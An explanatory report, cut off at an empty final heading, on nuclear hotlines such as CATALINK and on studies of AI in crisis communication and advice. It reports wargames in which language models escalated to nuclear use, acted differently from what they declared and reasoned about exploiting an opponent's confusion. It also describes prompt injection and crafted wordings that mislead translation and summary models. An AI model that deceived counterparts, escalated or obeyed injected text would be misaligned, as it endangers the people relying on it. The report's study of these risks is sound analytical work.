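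The Nautilus Institute estimates that all this would take about ten minutes at best, including starting the device and a first human translation. That is too slow for judging a missile warning under a ten-minute deadline, though it would have been a big improvement in 1962. To save time, the designers suggest that the two sides write and translate messages in advance and give each message a code. A government could then send a single number to say that a launch was a test. This also avoids translation errors without machine learning, but it works only for situations that someone has foreseen.

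Before two leaders can use CATALINK, their officials have to exchange secret keys in person. A network of nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 keys, one for each pair, for every pair to talk privately. Each sender could choose a cipher it trusts, so no government would have to rely on an American standard. Shared keys avoid the mathematics that quantum computers threaten, and probably also avoid what the newly found weaknesses affect. Users would still have to assume that the cipher itself is secure.

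With a shared key, the recipient knows that a message came from the other side but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the recipient also holds the key and could have written the message. That might encourage frankness, since a leader could plausibly deny a concession that a rival had leaked. It would also make it harder to hold a leader to a promise in public.

ROCCS would carry encrypted traffic all the time, even when no one was sending messages. A network that sat idle until a crisis would probably fail when officials first needed it, and constant traffic hides from eavesdroppers when two leaders start talking. The designers thought relays on ships were the most promising, partly because they would face less regulation than relays on land or aircraft. They also considered drones, balloons and small satellites.

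### Open code and mathematical proofs

Rivals will not use a hotline if they suspect it has a backdoor. The project addresses this by publishing the design and letting each state build its own equipment. All the prototype code is public. The processor would follow RISC-V, an open standard for chips, so that a government could have its Puck made in the factory it trusts most. A state without a suitable factory might need a neutral manufacturer that others could inspect.

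Publishing the code helps attackers study it, but it also lets more people find mistakes, and the code does not have to stay secret as long as the keys do. The designers plan to invite teams from around the world to try to break in. A state that builds its Puck domestically can make sure that device is sound, but an intruder who compromises the Puck at the other end can still read both sides' messages and forge replies.

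The Puck would use seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has been mathematically proven to follow a precise specification. The specification requires, for example, that one program can never read another's memory without permission. A computer checks every step of the proof, which covers every possible input, including cases that nobody thought to test.

The core of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. At a rule-of-thumb rate of one error per thousand lines, it would contain about ten errors, and the proof should rule out any that would violate the specification. The proof can't show that the specification itself is right, and it assumes that the chip works as its makers intended. It also doesn't cover the keyboard or screen.

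### Where learned software could go

CATALINK's guiding principle is that "complexity is the enemy of security", and its users are supposed to know what every line of code does. Machine learning conflicts with this principle because an engineer could understand every line of the short program that can run a neural network, but not the network's millions of learned weights. Proving that the network does its job would also require a specification, which engineers have trouble writing because nobody can define in advance every signal that a receiver should recognise. Researchers can prove much narrower properties of small networks, such as that a tiny change to one input will not change the answer.

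Machine learning should stay out of the Puck. Participants in the workshop that shaped the design wanted messages free of the errors that smartphones introduce when they "auto-correct" spelling and word choice, and a language model inside the device could make subtler errors of the same kind. A state that wanted machine translation could run it on a separate computer after the Puck had decrypted the message, and display the original alongside the translation.

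Learned routing could run in the Broker, which receives each message only after the Puck has encrypted it and attached a tag that reveals tampering. The program that estimates which routes are working could not read the message, and if it changed the message, the receiving Puck would reject it. A badly trained or compromised router could still delay or lose messages, but it could not forge one from a leader. Each government could also choose its own Broker software without asking a rival to trust it.

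Learned routing is less clearly worth having, because the Broker could send copies of a short message by every available route, as is done with launch orders. Machine learning would be more useful inside ROCCS, for choosing radio frequencies or detecting a jammer, as long as some relays kept conventional software in case the learned model failed.

A learned router could also weaken secrecy if it sent real messages by better paths than filler, because an eavesdropper could then see when leaders were talking, despite the constant traffic. The router must therefore be unable to tell real messages from filler. Under these conditions, and with a switch that turns the learned software off, CATALINK could use machine learning without giving up the principle where it matters most. An intruder might still reach the Puck through a complicated Broker, so the connection between them should carry only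 encrypted messages in a fixed format.

### Would leaders adopt it, and answer?

CATALINK is still a design and a proof of concept, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. The Swiss and German foreign ministries support it politically and financially, and the team has briefed governments with and without nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted it.

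The 2020 plan was more ambitious. It allowed a year and $10–12 million for a prototype Puck, and two years and about $20 million for a mesh network of 1,000 relays serving nine to fourteen states. This budget is very small by the standards of nuclear forces and may be too small for the task. The final stage had $10 million, or $10,000 a relay, and the plan left operating costs undecided. A relay that survives at sea, resists an electromagnetic pulse and runs continuously for years would probably cost more.

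The harder objection is political. Leaders have mostly refused to answer hotlines for reasons unrelated to equipment, so better equipment may not make them answer. Distrust could also stop governments from installing it. They might suspect an American-led project even if they could read all the code, and their own security services might dislike a link they had not designed.

The Institute for Security and Technology replies that CATALINK requires no concessions from states and would be useful even if only some of them joined. Partial membership would indeed be useful, but how useful depends heavily on which states join. If five of the nine nuclear-armed states joined, they would gain 10 of the 36 possible links. Several of those might duplicate links that already work, such as those among the United States, Britain and France. A single link between two hostile states that now have none could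 be more useful than all of these duplicates.

An unanswered message looks more suspicious on a very reliable link, as the earlier calculation about silence showed, so a link that leaders decline to use could make a crisis worse. The Institute therefore claims too much in saying it is "undoubtedly a stabilizing factor" that both sides know they can send each other secure messages almost instantly.

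The receipt answers the objection better. On an ordinary line, a caller who hears nothing may not know whether the message was lost or ignored. A CATALINK receipt would show that the other side had decrypted the message, and a missing receipt would suggest a fault, an attack or a Puck that nobody had switched on. The receipt would therefore remove some of the uncertainty even if the other leader never answered. It could also give that leader a reason to leave the Puck switched off, so the designers want governments to agree on how fast to respond and to keep the device near the leader at all times.

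Steins would start with voluntary rules for all hotlines, including round-the-clock staffing and a promise not to use them for threats, and expects progress to be slow. Regular use might help more than a declaration, because staff who exchange messages every day would notice if the other side refused to answer. Governments could begin with disaster response, which CATALINK's designers have proposed as another use for the system.

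## Tests of language models as translators and crisis analysts

Language models might help when a message arrives intact but is misunderstood, because they work on the meaning of the words. Signatures and receipts do not address this problem.

### What a model could do on a hotline

A language model could translate a message, mark its ambiguous phrases, and draft questions to find out which reading the sender meant. In a long exchange, it could summarise the earlier messages for officials who had just arrived. It could also suggest how the other side might read a draft reply. This last use is the riskiest because nobody can check a guess about a foreign leader's reaction until the leader reacts, whereas a bilingual official can check a translation against the original in minutes.

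Suppose American officers receive a six-word message from Moscow during a tense naval exercise: *Predupredim vashi sily do nachala puska*. The verb *predupredit* normally means to warn, but it can also mean to forestall, or act before someone else does. The message could therefore be a promise to give notice before a missile test or a threat to strike first.

| Reading | English translation | Translated back into Russian |
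|---|---|---|
| Notice | We will warn your forces before the launch begins. | *Predupredim vashi sily do nachala puska* |
| Threat | We will forestall your forces before the launch begins. | *Operedim vashi sily do nachala puska* |

An officer who saw both English versions would know at once that something was wrong. The back-translations, made by a program that has not seen the original, show that the difference lies entirely in the verb. But an officer who had only the first translation and checked it by back-translation would be falsely reassured, because the result matches Moscow's wording exactly. Asking the same model for a second translation might not help, since it would probably pick the common meaning again. It would be safer to ask for every reading a native speaker might accept.

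The model could then draft a question that avoids the ambiguous verb and asks whether Russia means to notify (*uvedomit*) the American forces or to act against them. An honest sender could clear this up in one line, and an evasive answer to such a direct question would be some evidence of bad intent.

### Errors in translation

Public tests of translation rarely use diplomatic messages, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of text. Current models seldom drop a "not", which is the simplest way to reverse a message. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models preserved negation almost perfectly in most languages. Chinese seemed to be an exception, but the researchers' automatic filter looked only for words like "not". When they read the apparent failures in translations from Chinese into English, they found that about 90% were antonyms, such as "unclear" for "not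 clear". Such substitutions are usually harmless, but "we are dissatisfied" sounds a little harder than "we are not satisfied", and diplomats choose between such phrases on purpose.

Legal text is closer to diplomacy, because one word can change who may do what. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from translated law exam questions. A Danish version turned 200 acres into 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. A Romanian version changed the estates of two dead people, which can sue a company, into their property, which has no such right. Other translations reversed the meaning of a statement or a period of time. A similar error in a message about how far ships must withdraw, or by when, could easily start a dispute over whether they had complied.

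*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) classifies 169 major errors in language models' translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. Omissions accounted for 52, mistakes about who did what for 22, additions for 20 and reversed negations for 18. The audit concentrated on translations that strayed unusually far from reference versions, so these figures indicate which serious errors are common, but not how often models make them. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52 omissions and 13 of the 18 negation errors, while GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind.

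Omissions are particularly dangerous on a hotline because the remaining text can still read well. If a translation of "we will act unless the ships leave by noon" loses its last six words, an ultimatum the recipient could meet becomes an announcement of attack. Errors in the degree of commitment also matter, because "we will respond", "we may respond" and "we reserve the right to respond" call for different replies. Published error rates for conditionals and commitments are scarce, but governments could measure them cheaply on old diplomatic messages that already have official translations. Unpublished messages would make the best test, because published ones may have been in a model's training data.

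Models seem to be worse at checking text than at producing it. *M-GATE* (2026) found that most models preserved meaning competently when translating widely used languages, but were close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. They were more likely to accept a faulty sentence than to reject a correct one. Judging a translation is a different task, but a checker with the same bias would approve bad translations. This is a reason to compare several complete translations, as with the Russian message, rather than ask a model whether one translation looks right.

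### The Chinese ship

A model's mistake in an intelligence report could do more damage than a mistranslation, because readers may never see the original material. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

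Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to generate the report. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. These accounts all depend on CNN's reporting, which relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The accounts differ over whether the chatbot or the analyst misidentified the cargo.

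Commanders who saw only the finished report would have had trouble telling that it relied on a chatbot's guess. If the report had linked each claim to a line of the manifest, a second analyst could have checked the claims quickly. The commanders would have learned little from a denial by Beijing. This misperception began inside one state, without any message from the other.

### Models playing national leaders

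In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in a crisis by putting five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of military and foreign policy for simulated nations. The models' actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. They took peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most of them escalated to violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

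The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, declared its own intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scored each action between −95 and 1,000, but the models could not see the scores.

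| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Average forecast error in games without a deadline | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation raised the lower level it had chosen. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Its typical peak was 175 points (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so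 Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

On average, the models did what they had declared only about 70% of the time, and Gemini did so only 50% of the time. Claude's actions matched its declarations in 84% of cases at low levels of escalation, but at levels between 200 and 500 points it escalated further than it had declared in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

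Forecasts were less accurate than they appear in the table. The scale reaches 1,000, but an error of 85 points can be serious because the lower steps are close together. Only 87 points separate a formal diplomatic protest, at 3, from air strikes deep inside the opponent's territory, at 90. When the models underestimated an opponent, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average.

The accidents come closest to testing how a misperception starts. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by a more severe one than the one the model chose, and only the side responsible was told that this had happened. A model could have explained the accident in a public statement, but Payne quotes reasoning from all three models about how to exploit the opponent's confusion, for example by using a new reputation for recklessness. If both sides behaved this way, even a working hotline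 between them would carry no explanation of the accident.

### How much the rules of the game mattered

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a state that launched such an attack alone could win. In one storyline, whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Each side also saw the other's declaration only after both had acted, so a message could never clear up a misunderstanding in time. A program trying to win under these rules had good reasons to escalate, so the results are weak evidence of how it would act if nuclear war would ruin the attacker too.

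Even the headline figure of 95% is uncertain. Payne describes it as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, but King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes it as the share with nuclear threats. Payne's scale places two kinds of threat above a tactical strike, so a game could count towards the 95% without either side using a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those three games ended without a strike, the share with actual use would be 81%.

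A small rerun supports the suspicion about the rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models chose their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. The states avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

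In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie instead suspect that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. An explanation based on goals fits League and Dawson's result better, since presumably the same training produced restraint in two of their three set-ups. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell the explanations apart.

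A much larger test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions to a state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the countries and wording and ran each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at roughly 8% to 22%.

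Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and the models, and from one escalation provoking another.

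Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks three times has a 49% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. The aide could then show the president whichever answer suited the aide's own view.

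### From leader to adviser

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A model playing a leader acts on its own choices, but when a model only advises, people can reject its advice or accept it too readily because of automation bias. The rates of nuclear use in these games are therefore poor predictors of what a president would do with a model's help.

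The models' forecasts are a better guide to how they would perform as advisers. In several games with deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents predicted from its earlier restraint that it would hold back again, just before it attacked. An adviser that made the same mistake might assure a president that a rival who had backed down twice would do so a third time. A model that never makes concessions may also leave them out of a list of options, and a leader under pressure might not notice.

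The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests something closer to an adviser's job, but models could not recommend sending a private signal or asking for more information, the options most relevant to a hotline. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions on escalation, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A useful test for crisis communication would let the model ask the other side a question and measure whether the answer improved its forecast.

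The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario, the nuclear power was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 93% of 30 runs when told to reason in English, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese about the same English text. Five of the nine models recommended strikes in most runs regardless of the language.

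In Touchent's game, launching always guaranteed victory, so the absolute rates are unrealistic. The difference between languages is still a warning for hotlines, because officials in two capitals could give the same model the same facts in their own languages and receive different advice. The test is worth repeating in Russian and Chinese, which Touchent did not include.

### Mapping how a crisis could escalate

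Some defence analysts think the alarming simulations overlook how models could help human planners. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that models should map possible paths through a crisis rather than try to predict its course. Keay gave a model material on doctrine, past crises and wargames, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

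Keay reports similar conclusions from exercises with people and treats them as corroboration. But the model's reading material included insights from wargames, so the agreement may be partly circular. A better check would be to run the model without that material and see whether the same pattern appeared.

Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that models estimate how China would respond to particular American strikes. In his hypothetical example, the model gives a 68% chance of conventional retaliation after an American attack on a naval base, a 20% chance of no response and a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary's response better than people can, not using them would be irresponsible.

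It is difficult to test whether they can. To show with 95% confidence that 12% was too high, planners would need to see 24 comparable strikes pass without a nuclear response, but almost no comparable strikes have occurred. The model could still be right, but nobody would have grounds for preferring 12% to 3% or 30%. Keay's maps are easier to defend because planners can benefit from learning about a path they had overlooked, even if its probability is unknown.

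Forecasts made during real conflicts provide better evidence than simulations. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) records models' answers at successive stages of a war, while its outcome was still unknown, which makes it less tempting to judge them with hindsight. Some models anticipated escalation before the fighting began, though their performance varied by subject. A leader deciding how much weight to give such a warning would also need to know how often the same models predict wars that never happen.

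Models may also share biases about particular countries. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers do not call this difference a bias, because some of it could reflect the two countries' real policies.

In an informal experiment, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5's decisions varied with the countries involved. The model had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians by bombing a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. In a confrontation between the United States and China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States and never when it played China.

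A model with this leaning might well predict too much restraint if planners asked it how China would respond to an American attack. Fitoussi found no such pattern in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and only a weaker one in the smaller Haiku 5.5, so planners could not assume that results for one model applied to another. Comparing several models would help only if their biases differed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry less about a model's biases than about its effect on people. They argue that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information. The last point applies to Keay's suggestion that AI analysts could examine millions of scenarios. A president with ten minutes to decide could not use that many, but planners could study them in peacetime and bring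 a few overlooked possibilities into a crisis. A more modest use, for hotline messages, would be to ask the model for five ways Moscow might misread a draft and have a Russia specialist cross out the implausible ones.

### Text written to mislead a model

A language model receives both its instructions and the text it has to process as words, and may confuse the two. A rival can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the text, a method called prompt injection. For instance, the rival might add a line to its message instructing any software that reads it to describe the contents as routine. A signature check would not stop this, because the rival did write the message.

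Putting explicit instructions to the model in a hotline message would probably fail, since an interpreter would notice them and the sender would look dishonest. A more careful opponent could instead test thousands of innocent-looking wordings on a copy of the model until one produced a misleading summary. This resembles the use of crafted interference to fool radio classifiers. The risk seems greater for intelligence summaries, which may draw on thousands of web pages that no analyst reads.

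Small changes in wording can shift a model's advice even without an attack. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points. The rates for GPT and GLM rose by about four points, and the other five models showed no significant change. In Touchent's scenario where a strike was unnecessary, telling Claude Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, though the instruction had nothing to do with the merits of striking.

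An intruder who could alter the model itself could change translations more precisely. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* reports a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponds to negation. Even when models had translated a Chinese sentence with an antonym, removing this pattern reversed the meaning 68% of the time. On a hotline, the same change could turn "we have not launched" into "we have launched" in an otherwise fluent translation.

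A second model from another developer would probably catch that reversal, and so would an interpreter who read the original before the machine translation. There would usually be time for either check, as there was on the Moscow–Washington line in 1967, except during a missile warning.

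## Crisis exercises and surveys with human participants

Researchers have also put people, including some officials and military officers, in hypothetical nuclear crises to see what they do when a communication link fails or an AI system advises them. No publicly known study has had participants play the same crisis with and without AI in the communication channel, so the existing evidence covers AI and communication separately.

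### Exercises in Geneva and Washington

On 18 February 2026, diplomats, policy experts and technologists met in Geneva to play out a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), damage to undersea cables cut the internet and secure military communications at the start, and other faults followed over several turns.

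As more links failed, the players became less able to tell deliberate deception from a technical breakdown. They considered reaching the other side through social media or public addresses, but these raised new doubts about who and what to believe. Go-betweens and official diplomats could help confirm that a message was genuine, but using them might take too long.

Outages, like sensor alarms, are much weaker evidence of an attack if they share a cause. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1%, and each outage is three times as likely during an attack as otherwise. Three independent outages raise the estimate to about 21%, but three outages from one broken cable raise it to only about 3%. A leader who can't find out what caused the outages doesn't know which figure to use. Monitoring software might help by tracing all three to the same cable, though an accurate network map might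 do just as well.

The exercise tested communication without AI in the channel. The Institute for Security and Technology calls its findings preliminary and does not report how many people played or tally their decisions. It concludes that a lack of trusted, resilient links could speed up escalation. That is plausible, but no second group played the same crisis on working links, so the exercise cannot show how much of the trouble the outages caused. The institute also proposes its own design, CATALINK, as the fallback for such a crisis, but does not describe any round in which players had access to it.

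The faults in the exercise were technical, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a government refuses to answer, which has been the more common problem with hotlines. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, warned the same workshop that even the most resilient military link fails if one side hesitates to respond.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an exercise the institute held in Washington on 10 April 2025. More than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society discussed four hypothetical worlds, with names such as "AI Arms Race" and "Human Controlled Stability". The worlds differed in how far nuclear states had integrated AI into NC3, how they governed it and how closely people oversaw it. For each world, groups considered the use of AI in missile warning, targeting and decision support.

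This structured discussion of AI did not test any communication channel, and the published account contains no measured results. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) considers it useful but distinguishes it from experimental wargaming, in which researchers keep the rules simple, change one thing, such as whether players have AI advice, and run the game dozens or hundreds of times. The Washington worlds differed in several ways, so even careful records might not have shown which difference mattered.

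The participants at both events probably resembled real advisers more than students or members of the public would. But people who choose to spend a day at a workshop on nuclear risk may also be more worried about it than the officials on duty in a crisis.

### A wargame about hacking NC3

A much larger wargame tested how people behave when they think a command system might fail. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. Each team had four to six people, who chose roles such as head of state and defence minister. In the first of two crises, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and sends in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Playing both crises took about three hours.

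The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against their own NC3. A third group had both the exploit and this weakness, and a fourth had neither. The briefings described the exploit and the weakness in nearly identical words.

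| | Neither | Weakness only | Exploit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | 28% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
| Used the exploit, first crisis | – | – | 45% | roughly 22% |
| Used the exploit, second crisis | – | – | 82% | 92% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second crisis | 0% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the exploit. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each starting position had at most 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% is about three. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had it would be less than one in 500. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore probably real, but the difference between six teams and three could easily be luck.

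Much of the earlier literature predicted that fear of losing command links would push a state to strike early. In the game, weakness mostly had the opposite effect. Among players on teams with only the weakness, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

Players had much more faith in the exploit than in the weakness, even though the briefings described both as equally uncertain. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis. In that crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on the exploit, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

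Some teams with the weakness tried to compensate by giving up central control over launches. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the NC3 system succeeded, and to tell the neighbour about this policy. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams were sacrificing the "never" half of the always/never requirement to protect the "always" half. Leaders who trusted an internal link to survive would not have this reason to give up control.

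If a state makes its links harder to hack and its rival notices, the rival loses confidence in its exploit. The game suggests that the rival would then act like the teams without an exploit, none of which used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more paths between them, partly to make attackers less sure of success. Machine learning could help with rerouting, but it could also encourage an attacker who had a copy of the model and thought they knew how to make it fail. A state that protects its own links while keeping an exploit against its rival may become bolder, though the difference between the two groups with exploits is too small to establish this.

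The game did not test AI or a hotline. Teams wrote one plan for each crisis and never faced an opponent, so they could not ask the neighbour a question or misread its answer. The researchers chose this design to keep the teams comparable. They also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than it would probably be against a real NC3 system.

Many players came to the game through universities, laboratories and military events, so they were not a random sample. About 71% were American and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% called themselves nuclear experts. They seem to have paid attention, since 97.5% of participants in an online version of the game correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who received the same material as a survey.

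### Threats to let a machine launch

A leader might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. In theory, this commits the leader to the threat, because a computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find such threats credible.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, he keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons and gave their views on whether Britain should defy the threat.

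Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, then on about 1,060 others in February 2024 with less dramatic wording. In October 2024 they put both versions to 117 members of the British parliament. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
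|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The members of parliament put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39% in both versions, but support for defying the automated threat was about 9 percentage points lower, a difference of ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

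In their essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarised the study as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This is a fair description of the first public sample, but it is too simple for the members of parliament, the respondents closest to being leaders, who did not find the automated threats more credible.

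The experiments tested AI in the launch decision. They did not test a communication channel, because every respondent received the threat clearly and read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. The results are still relevant to the worry that machine learning in NC3 would make rivals more afraid of an accidental launch. The members of parliament put the risk of accidental use at about 26% with Putin in control and 28% with AI in control, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If giving AI control of the launch raised their estimate so little, using a neural network in a radio receiver would probably raise it even less.

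However, British politicians are a poor guide to how Russian or Chinese generals would react. The sample roughly matched the House of Commons by party, but respondents risked nothing by standing firm in a survey, while a prime minister who defied the same threat might risk the loss of a city.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both mistakes have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 involving American Patriot air-defence missiles, in which three people died. Automated tracking and identification failed, and crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of too little trust. By their account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight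 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. The researchers could therefore see who gave up a right answer for bad advice and who kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

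People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make some of them worse at using it. However, the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Answers also depended on the task's difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be.

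Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and only 45% of those invited by email took part, for a small amount of course credit.

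Both studies tested advice from AI, not communication between people. The task resembles a watch officer's job of deciding what a radar track represents more than a president's job of judging what a foreign leader means. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers.

Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors from automation bias when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate communication software could therefore let more mistakes through. Suppose a translation program makes a serious mistake in 1% of messages, and an alert interpreter catches 80% of these mistakes. Two mistakes in every 1,000 messages get through. If a better program halves the error rate to 0.5%, but the interpreter comes to trust it and catches only half the mistakes, 2.5 in every 1,000 get through.

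Reports from real wars are harder to interpret than experiments, in which researchers know the right answer and can time each person's checks. Rautenbach cites claims by unnamed Israeli officers that they checked targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, for as little as 20 seconds each, but notes that the claims are largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

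### What practitioners expect

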